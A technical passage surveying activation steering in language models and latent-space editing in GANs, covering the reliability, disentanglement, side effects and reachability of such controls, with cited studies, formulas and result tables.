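Steering vectors depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a behaviour or concept corresponds roughly to one direction in activation space. In the simplest case, the later layers would compute a score for the behaviour as a dot product w·h, with fixed weights w. Steering would then change the score by

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\, w \cdot v.$$

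If the network were linear, adding the vector would change the output in the same direction and by the same amount for every input, because the change would not depend on the activations h. Real networks are not linear, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Success on inputs like those used to build the vector is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the hypothesis is a stronger claim, that the same direction works everywhere.

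Steering vectors use the same arithmetic as a GAN's latent directions, where moving a latent code z along a direction n, to z + αn, makes a face look older. In both cases, researchers find the direction by comparing examples with and without the attribute. A GAN's latent codes come from a known distribution, which gives some idea of how far an edit can safely go, but a language model's activations don't, so researchers find a safe strength by trial and error. Each generated word also becomes part of the context for everything after it, so a small change to the activations can lead to quite different text.

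### From one pair of words to learned vectors

Activation addition, which preceded the contrastive method, needs only one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love". They scaled the difference and added it to the activations near the start of a new prompt, not at every later token. The model then continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. A single pair is quick to try, but the resulting vector is noisy because it includes every other difference between the two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues average over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise.

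Sparse autoencoders, which Castillo and colleagues used to label their training text, provide directions without contrasting pairs. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, with nearly all entries zero. The decoder rebuilds x approximately as a constant plus a weighted sum of learned vectors, $\sum_j z_j d_j$. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the number of non-zero entries. Each $d_j$ is a possible steering vector, but someone still has to work out what it represents.

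The program can add the chosen vector $d_f$ at a fixed strength, or it can "clamp" the feature by setting its entry in z to α. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use, the program also restores whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The edit then simplifies to

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \bigl(\alpha - z_f(x)\bigr)\, d_f.$$

Clamping therefore changes the activation less when the feature is already strong, whereas contrastive addition makes the same change whatever the starting point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as one of contrastive addition's major limitations. The same α can have a mild effect on one prompt and an extreme effect on another.

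A third approach is to learn the vector by gradient descent. Researchers keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the vector until the steered model gives a high probability to example texts that show the behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called ReFT-r1, which trains one vector w both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. The dot product of w with a token's activation h measures how strongly the concept is present at that token. During training, ReFT-r1 adds w to the activations in proportion to the average of the largest dot products, so an error in detection also harms the steering.

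### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most early studies reported average effects, but Tan and colleagues looked at individual inputs. They tested contrastive addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets with two chat models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. For each question, they measured the difference between the two answers' logits, the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to the results and called its slope steerability, which should be positive.

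On several datasets, adding the vector made the desired answer less likely for almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation between inputs came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised the training data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but some datasets were still easier to steer when it was A, and others when it was B.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with the same Llama model on 36 datasets. Steering lowered the desired answer's relative score on about a third of all test inputs, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. These figures include even tiny drops, so many of these answers may not have changed. But if the later layers were linear, each dataset's figure would be either 0% or 100%.

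Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors worked about equally well on average, but vectors for the same behaviour were sometimes nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has one true direction.

Tan and colleagues found that datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors that worked in the original setting also tended to work when the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. But the vectors transferred less well to settings where the unsteered model behaved differently, which is a problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it does not normally do.

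Other kinds of vector have also proved unreliable. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors, which are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. To build a function vector for translation, for example, researchers run the model on prompts containing pairs of translated words and average the output of each of several selected attention heads, which move information between tokens. The sum of these averages is the function vector, which they add to the model's activations on a prompt without examples.

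Da Silva and colleagues tested steering vectors on 11 tasks and up to 36 models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They measured how often a vector reached at least 90% of the same model's accuracy with five worked examples. Function vectors reached this threshold in 20% of model-task combinations with the default settings, and in 52% after an extensive search for better settings. Task vectors, which replace the activations instead of adding to them, reached it in 35%. The original studies had tested only a handful of models, so their success may have depended partly on which models were used.

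### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. For each test, they drew 500 concepts from a published list of sparse-autoencoder features and used another language model to write examples containing each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half with it and half without. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

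For each concept, the model had to follow ten everyday instructions while working the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{relevance} + 1/\text{fluency}},$$

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but an answer that is fluent and relevant and never mentions the concept gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best one on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

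They also tested how well each method detects the concept in existing text. The detection score below is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
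| LoRA, fine-tuning with small added matrices | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Prompting clearly performed best on AxBench, and the difference of means, the vector used in contrastive addition, scored far lower. This vector does better in Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, where it only has to shift probability between two given answers, whereas AxBench requires a whole response that stays fluent and relevant.

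InterFaceGAN takes its age direction from a linear classifier, and that direction edits faces well. With language models, however, AxBench found that the linear classifier's direction was nearly the best at detecting concepts but nearly the worst at steering towards them. A direction can help detect a concept even if the model's later layers don't use that direction to express it.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because automatically written labels often misdescribe what a feature does. They matched features to tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept only the 50 best-matched pairs for each forum, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though not as well as prompting. This shows that well-chosen features can steer, but a user who wants a particular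 concept may not find a feature for it.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun and colleagues found two signs in the training activations that help predict which steering vectors will fail. The first is whether the differences between pairs point the same way. In the potato example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, 3) have cosines of 0.95 and 0.98 with their average, (2, 2). Differences of (5, −1) and (−1, 5) would give the same vector, but with cosines of only 0.55, and such a vector tends to steer less reliably. The second sign is whether the two groups of activations overlap along the line through their means.

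Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\text{spread of } h^{+} + \text{spread of } h^{-}},$$

where the spread is the sum of a group's variances over all dimensions. For the potato sentences this is 8/(1.25 + 0.25), or about 5.3. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which accounts for a little over half of the variation.

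To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction and added other features as noise. The ratio tracked how well v recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that many vectors fail because they point the wrong way, in which case cleaner data might help. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) offers the less hopeful explanation that some behaviours have no good straight-line approximation. The artificial test can't show which explanation is right, since it assumes that a true direction exists.

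Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens. This method takes activations from an earlier layer and converts them into token scores using the model's final step. If the correct answer gets the highest score, a difference of means should steer well at that layer. If only a more complex trained network can recover the answer, the information is present but a simple vector cannot use it. If neither the logit lens nor such a network can recover the answer, Billa expects no steering method to work.

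Gemma 2's handling of capital cities is an example of the middle case. A trained network recovered the answers perfectly, but the logit lens got at most 28% right. Billa also steered prompts whose answer was "London" towards "Paris". This worked at the late layer indicated by the logit lens but had no effect at the middle layer, where people usually steer.

The lens's best accuracy predicted the strength of steering across 24 sets of concepts with two possible answers each, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Across tasks with more varied formats, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The method also requires one-token answers, so it suits facts better than traits such as sycophancy.

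Steering with sparse-autoencoder features is harder to predict. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features with many close neighbours in activation space are harder to steer, but the correlations were only about −0.2 to −0.3 in one set of tests. Geometry may also make it easier to find a good layer and steering strength. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) relates geometry to the effort this search takes, and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses it to narrow the choice of layers. That paper also proposes checking individual outputs by where their activations fall on the line between the two means.

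A vector that steers a behaviour may not represent that behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) examined a vector for controlling when models call external tools. In unsteered text, activations at tool calls often fell into two groups at different angles to the vector, so the paper concludes that the vector does not correspond to a stable direction for tool use.

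In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested whether a vector meant to reduce sycophancy had more effect than other vectors that disturbed unrelated text equally. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it shifted the answer scores by 4.2 on average, more than any of 320 random directions. A stricter comparison used 320 vectors built from the same training pairs, but with random swaps of which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these vectors beat the real one, so it missed the significance threshold set in advance. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, so the failure doesn't show that the effect was unrelated to sycophancy. But scores on at least seven of the 128 test questions moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more, and accuracy on independent questions did not improve reliably.

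### The case for steering

Defenders of steering emphasise that α can take any value, whereas a prompt can only describe how much of a behaviour the user wants. Panickssery and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering can add to the effect of a prompt. They measured corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction and modification, by the average probability of answers that showed it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, this was 0.57 without any control, 0.79 with a prompt, 0.83 with a vector and 0.93 with both. For sycophancy, however, adding the vector lowered the probability of sycophantic answers from 0.63 to 0.60.

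The useful range of α is limited, though. In AxBench, stronger steering with every kind of vector made answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, the concept also began to disappear once the vector was too strong.

Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so one copy of a model can serve many users with different vectors, and an operator can switch a vector off at once. Making a vector takes less computation than fine-tuning, but both can be quick. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two. Unlike prompting, which anyone who can use a chat model can do, steering requires access to the model's activations.

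Better steering vectors have narrowed the gap with prompting, which is the strongest reply to AxBench, but the gap widened again in the larger Gemma model. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means, and at one layer of the smaller model it reached 0.633, close to prompting's 0.698. In the larger model, prompting improved to about 1.07 while ReFT-r1 scored no higher than before. LoReFT, which came second overall, also edits activations, although Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning.

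Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow prompts. Turner and colleagues' results support this. They tested OPT, a model without instruction training, on text likely to draw toxic continuations. A prompt raised the average toxicity of the continuations from 0.134 to 0.200, while a steering vector lowered it to 0.112. Most people now use models with instruction training, and a prompt is usually the better way to get a cheerful sentence from those models. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research, where changing a feature and observing the output can test what that feature represents.

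## Disentanglement, or whether one control changes one thing

Disentanglement is the degree to which a control changes only one attribute. A steering vector for cheerfulness may also make a model's answers longer, much as an age direction can add glasses to a face. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) pairs disentanglement with completeness, the degree to which a single control is enough for each attribute. A face editor with separate sliders for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses is disentangled but incomplete for age, because ageing a face means moving several of them. If the editor instead has one "old" slider that also adds glasses, it is complete for age but entangled.

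Disentanglement is a property of a model's controls, while statistical independence is a property of the data and depends on how often attributes occur together. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of height and foot length. Tall people tend to have long feet, so the two are correlated in any ordinary collection of photographs, but a disentangled control would lengthen the feet without making the person taller. Conversely, two attributes may be independent in the data even though each of a model's controls changes both.

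### InfoGAN's extra term

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, tried to obtain separate controls without any labels. They split a GAN's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, for example one choice among ten values and two numbers between −1 and 1. The usual GAN objective lets the generator ignore c entirely. They therefore reward the mutual information between the code and the image, which measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code:

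$$I(c;\,G(z,c)) = H(c) - H(c \mid G(z,c)), \qquad \min_G \max_D\; V - \lambda\, I(c;\,G(z,c)).$$

For ten equally likely values, H(c) is log 10, or about 2.30. If the code can be determined from every image, the second term is zero and the mutual information is 2.30. If the code has no effect on the images, the mutual information is zero.

Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each code given an image, which is unavailable. A further network Q estimates the code from the image instead, and training maximises a quantity that can never exceed the mutual information:

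$$\text{mean}\,\log Q(c \mid G(z,c)) + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\,G(z,c)).$$

Q does much the same job as AC-GAN's classifier, except that nobody has decided in advance what the code means.

On handwritten digits, the bound quickly reached 2.30. The ten-valued code mostly selected which digit appeared, with a 5% error rate after the researchers matched its values to digits. The two continuous codes controlled slant and width. In a GAN without the extra term, changing the code had no clear meaning. On celebrity photographs, InfoGAN learned codes for hairstyle, glasses and emotion.

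Still, the term rewards codes that Q can recover, which is a weaker requirement than disentanglement. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible mixing of the codes, so a generator in which both continuous codes changed both slant and width could score just as well. Something else must also have contributed to the clean separation, perhaps the design of the networks or the use of a ten-valued code for a dataset with ten digits.

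### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this dependence on built-in assumptions is unavoidable. Their theorem applies when two or more statistically independent factors produce the data and the learner receives only the resulting images. It places no restriction on how the factors produce the images.

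The argument is easiest to follow with two factors, say age $z_1$ and hair length $z_2$, each following a standard bell curve. Define two new quantities:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each again follows a standard bell curve, and the two are independent, since their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Anyone who knows $u_1$ and $u_2$ can recover age and hair length. The underlying factors could therefore be age and hair length, or they could equally well be "older with longer hair" and "older with shorter hair", because both pairs produce exactly the same images in the same proportions. A model whose controls match the first pair is completely entangled when judged by the second, and no number of photographs can provide evidence for one pair over the other.

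The same method works for factors with other distributions if we first stretch each one into a bell curve, then mix them as above and undo the stretching. Locatello and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such mixtures.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so real images may still have a structure that the right kind of network would pick up. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may naturally converge on the disentangled solution rather than an equivalent entangled one. Supervision can also help, even without a full set of labels. Pairs of images that share some factors can be enough, and GAN-Control includes such pairs in every training batch.

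Locatello and colleagues tested whether the assumptions built into popular methods were good enough by training more than 12,000 models on seven simple image datasets with known factors. The models were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers that started each training run. Telling a good run from a bad one required labels. When the researchers took settings that had scored well on one dataset and one measure and tried them on others, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 54.9% of the time. They tested no GANs, so the results are only indirect evidence about them.

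### StyleGAN's three spaces

StyleGAN's design contains an assumption that seems to help with disentanglement. Its mapping network turns the latent code z, in the space Z, into the internal code w, in the space W. Each layer of the generator then computes style parameters from w, one for each of the layer's channels (the grids of image features it works on). Together these parameters form the space S, or StyleSpace. In a version of StyleGAN2 for 1,024-pixel images, W has 512 dimensions and S has 9,088.

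*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), which introduced StyleGAN, explains why Z is bound to be entangled. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. The codes in Z follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution with no gaps, so the generator has to bend the relation between codes and attributes until no code produces a long-haired man. As a result, a straight step in Z tends to change several attributes at once. Codes in W can follow whatever distribution the mapping network learns, so the network can undo much of the bending.

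The paper tested this by fitting flat boundaries for 40 attributes and measuring how well they sorted the codes. A perfect score is 1, and higher scores are worse. A traditional generator scored 10.78 in Z. Adding an eight-layer mapping network in front of it raised the score in Z to 170.29, but the score in W was 6.52. The full StyleGAN scored 3.79 in W. The mapping network apparently handles most of the entanglement, so the generator receives a simpler code.

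Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman went one step further, to S. They generated 500,000 faces with StyleGAN2, scored them for 31 attributes, and trained predictors to predict the attributes of the most clear-cut faces from their codes. They measured disentanglement, which is high if each number in the code helps to predict only one attribute, and completeness, which is high if each attribute depends on only one number. The last column gives the accuracy of the predictions.

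| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The scores depend on the sample. In a separate comparison with less natural faces and fewer attributes, S scored only 0.63 and 0.81. The scores also measure how well a number predicts an attribute, but changing that number may not change the attribute, as AxBench found for language models.

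The researchers therefore changed one channel at a time. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that changed the attribute cleanly. The other ten included youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones, which are correlated with other features in the training photographs, as high cheekbones are with smiling. No single channel made a face younger or older, but there were separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. A user could change only the first two to make the woman in our portrait look older without giving her glasses.

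They also compared side effects. They adjusted each method's edit until it changed the target attribute's score by the same amount, then measured how much all the other scores changed. Edits in S changed the other scores less than InterFaceGAN or GANSpace did for all three attributes tested (gender, grey hair and lipstick). This advantage is harder to keep with a real photograph, because inverting the photograph into S gives less natural edits than inverting it into W.

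### A fringe on a man's face

The hardest cases involve attributes that rarely occur together in training. Shabrina, Putri and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints*, used a StyleGAN2 editor to add a fringe to men's faces. Fringes appear mostly on women in the celebrity photographs they used. The edits added the fringe, but they also added what looked like makeup and changed the men's faces in gender-related ways.

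To guard against this, the editor's training already penalised changes in attributes that a language model predicted were likely to change along with the fringe. But the editor still altered the code at all 18 layers of the generator. Shabrina and colleagues measured changes of 0.13 to 0.16 in the layers they associated with gender and makeup.

To fix this, they locked 14 of the layers and allowed changes only in the four they associated with hairstyle and medium-sized facial features. The measured change in gender and makeup fell almost to zero, but that was guaranteed because they measured changes to the code in the layers they had just locked and did not score the images for gender or makeup. The total size of the edit also fell from 23.1 to 13.2, and a smaller edit usually disturbs less of everything. The sample pictures do look better, with a fringe and no obvious makeup, but they show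 only one man and one woman. Locking layers also can't protect an attribute controlled by the same layer as the fringe.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

A language model has many more attributes that might change by accident. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such changes in three models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and admitting uncertainty, and built a difference-of-means vector for each. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers applied each vector at five strengths to six kinds of prompt, including coding problems, angry complaints and borderline harmful requests. A separate language model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

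Each entry in a cross-effect matrix is the slope of behaviour j's rating as the strength of vector i increases. If the vectors were perfectly disentangled, each would affect only its own behaviour, and all the other entries would be zero. Of those other entries, 33–50% reliably differed from zero, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median reliable side effect was 0.20–0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

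Many of these effects were asymmetric. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made answers express more uncertainty, while steering towards expressing uncertainty made them less thorough. Of the pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. This undermines the common practice of checking for side effects by comparing vectors, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order and so can't predict a positive effect one way and a negative effect the other. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternatives 23%.

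About 64% of the variation in the matrices followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. When the researchers removed this pattern, roughly half of the reliable side effects remained largely unchanged. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

The ratings warrant some caution. A second language model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours the researchers checked.

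Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects from unsteered text alone. They fitted a matrix P that estimates how a change at the steered layer carries through to a later layer, and a probe $r_j$ that recognises behaviour j there. The predicted effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour j is

$$r_j \cdot (P v_i).$$

Because the method uses a vector for i and a probe for j, its predicted effect of i on j can differ from that of j on i. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always choosing the more common sign. This accuracy is enough to suggest which behaviours to test before using a vector, but not to replace the tests.

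Projection, which removed the unwanted glasses from InterFaceGAN's edits in Z, is less dependable in language models. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) applied it to the vectors for two behaviours at every layer. The projected vector kept its own behaviour but still produced the other at rates of up to 80%. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) added a training penalty that pushes feature directions towards being perpendicular, and found no significant loss of accuracy on mathematics in a 2-billion-parameter model. Perpendicular directions are evidently achievable, but the failure of projection suggests that they won't guarantee separate behaviours.

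One reason may be that it is hard to write examples that show only one trait. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) looked at vectors for warmth and sycophancy. The training texts were supposed to show one trait at a time, but hardly any of their activations fell in the region for warm and not sycophantic. Warm text that doesn't flatter is missing from this data, much as long-haired men are missing in the StyleGAN example.

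Many different steering vectors can produce the same intended behaviour, much as many descriptions fit the same photographs in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random vectors per test, the average difference was 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations, which counts as negligible. Vectors that pass the same test may still have different side effects.

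### The price of a stronger effect

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* SteerScope uses 15 metrics to compare the benefits and side effects of 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. The researchers tested the methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using the same kind of concepts as AxBench. They rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. They also averaged 11 measures of damage, covering areas such as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse.

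In both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better kind of prompting also did more damage on this average. One of the most effective, A-PSR, learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. In a test of the smaller model with English instructions, it raised concept expression by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points on another scale from 0 to 2, while prompting lowered it by 0.11.

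The result depends on how much weight each kind of damage gets, and some activation methods beat prompting on single measures. Both models come from one family, and every method that acts at a single site was applied at layer 20. Even so, the comparison corrects the impression AxBench alone could give that methods such as A-PSR are better than prompting. They beat prompting on AxBench's overall score, but that score counts only relevance and fluency as side effects.

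Damage generally grew with strength. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, offer a theory of how fast. Let B be the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one, and let r be the steering strength. If the vector's total effect on the last layer separates desired from undesired answers by some margin, then

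$$B(r) \;\ge\; \tanh\bigl(k r + \operatorname{arctanh} B(0)\bigr),$$

where k depends on the model and the margin. This curve rises roughly in a straight line and flattens as it approaches 1. If B starts very close to −1, it stays low for a while before it rises.

The second result concerns questions unrelated to the behaviour. It assumes that steering adds random amounts to the scores of the likeliest answers. If p is the probability of the correct answer without steering, then, leaving out constants that loosen the bound,

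$$p(r) \;\le\; \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} m^2 r^2\right)}$$

with high probability, where m measures the size of the disturbance. The damage depends on r² because random pushes are as likely to help the correct answer as to hurt it, so their first-order effects cancel. With B(0) = −0.5, p = 0.8, k = 0.5 and m = 0.4, the formulas give:

| Strength r | Lower bound on B | Upper bound on correct answers |
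|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 improves behaviour by 0.45 and lowers accuracy by 0.01. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 improves behaviour by 0.36 and lowers accuracy by 0.16. Wolf and colleagues conclude that gentle steering is efficient, and their tests on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters fit the curves. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the average behaviour from negative to positive, with only a moderate loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

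However, the theorems alone don't establish that gentle steering is safe. The first assumes that the vector pushes the right way on the given question, but Tan and colleagues found many inputs on which it pushes the wrong way. The second gives only an upper limit on accuracy, so at any steering strength the true loss of accuracy could be larger than the limit implies.

The assumption that damage is random is also doubtful for behaviours related to the target. If a vector consistently makes answers less thorough, the pushes don't cancel, and the side effect grows in proportion to r from the start. Ong and colleagues found that straight lines were a good fit for the side effects they measured. SteerScope reports that some weak vectors improved unrelated scores, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement, which random noise would not explain. Gentle steering may therefore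 spare a model's general knowledge while still shifting the behaviours most closely linked to the target.

### Attributes that belong together

Complete separation also conflicts with the aim of imitating the data. If a model had independent sliders for height and foot length and set both at random, it would produce tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in photographs. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that when the true factors are correlated and a model draws the numbers in its code independently, it can match the data perfectly only if its code is entangled. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) adds that correlated attributes can't be stored in independent parts of a code, even with full labels. It proposes a weaker goal, conditional independence. For instance, the part of the code for age should carry no information about glasses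 beyond what the person's age already gives.

A user's controls don't have to meet the stricter condition, because the user sets them deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for wanting separate controls even when attributes are correlated. A model with separate factors should work better when the correlation changes, for example with people of a different age group. It can also produce cases that are missing from the data. Finally, it is easier to check whether decisions are fair to a protected group when the protected attribute is separate from the others.

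*CausalGAN* (2017) shows most clearly the difference between imitating a correlation and overriding it. Its GAN includes a diagram of which attributes influence which. In the training photographs, practically everyone with a moustache is a man, so asking for typical images with a moustache gives only men. CausalGAN can also set the moustache by intervention, which leaves the attributes that influence it unchanged. Since a moustache doesn't make anyone male, the share of men stays at 42%, as in the data overall, and the model generates women with moustaches although it had no examples of them in training. Both results are correct, but for different requests. A film studio that wants a realistic crowd needs typical images, while a person trying out a moustache on their own portrait needs the intervention.

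People have to supply the diagram, because the photographs alone don't determine it. In our portrait, wrinkles are part of what it means to look seventy, so an age control that left the skin smooth would have failed. Glasses only tend to accompany age, so the user should be able to raise the age without adding them. Some attributes of text are also linked by meaning. Even a better vector couldn't make the answer to a complicated question both thorough and one sentence long.

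Other links are worth working hard to break. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that making a model less willing to give in to unsupported objections can also make it less willing to change its answer when the user offers good evidence. Both involve changing an answer after a user disagrees, so one vector could plausibly affect both. But a useful assistant has to resist unsupported objections and still respond to good evidence, so a control that reduces both behaviors makes the model less sycophantic but more stubborn.

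## Reachability and calibration of what users ask for

A control can change one attribute without affecting others and still not give users what they ask for. Suppose someone asks a chat model for a story that is 25% formal, and a formality scorer rates the result at 60%. The model may be unable to write casual stories at all, or may write them only in response to prompts this user would never try. It may be able to write one in a fresh conversation but not in this one, which began with a formal exchange about a contract. Or it may write plenty of casual stories, but not when asked for 25% formality.

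Evaluating control therefore means checking whether the generator can produce the output, whether some input reaches it, whether an input reaches it from every starting point, and whether the result matches the request.

### Reachable sets, controllable sets and calibration

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, take their definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft and power grids. A conversation starts from some opening text $x_0$. The user then supplies inputs $u_0, u_1$ and so on, and after t turns an attribute scorer gives the output a value $y_t$. The reachable set contains every value that some permitted inputs can produce from that opening:

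$$R(x_0, t) = \{\, y : \text{some permitted inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \text{ lead to } y_t = y \,\}.$$

The set of reachable outputs depends on which inputs are permitted. These could be all strings of text, only requests that follow a template, or only steering vectors below a certain strength. Similarly, Jahanian and colleagues could not produce a rotated pizza with their latent direction, whatever else BigGAN could produce.

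The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting point. This standard is so strict that a single adversarial opening can empty the set, as Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) point out in *Controllable AI*. Cheng and colleagues therefore use the α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting points. Suppose there are four openings, and a model can reply formally after all of them but casually after only three. The strict set then contains only "formal", while the α-controllable set with α = 0.25 contains both "formal" and "casual".

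Calibration is how closely the delivered value matches the requested one. Suppose a user asks for formality levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and gets 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Every level is reachable, but the results miss the requests by 0.4 on average. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern when they asked image models for a given colour saturation. FLUX-s and SDXL covered the whole range, but the correlation between request and result was below 0.1. Conversely, SmolLM3-3B, a small language model, was highly accurate on average when asked for an odd or an even number, but it failed from too many openings for both answers to count as controllable.

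### Estimating the sets by sampling

No one can work out a large model's reachable set from its weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their program draws permitted inputs at random, runs the conversation, scores the result and adds that score to the estimated set. For a continuous score such as formality, they divide the range into N bins and accept a result within a margin γ of the target.

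The number of samples needed follows from a short argument. If an outcome has probability at least p, one sample misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one that is this common is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and taking at least one sample per outcome, gives

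$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

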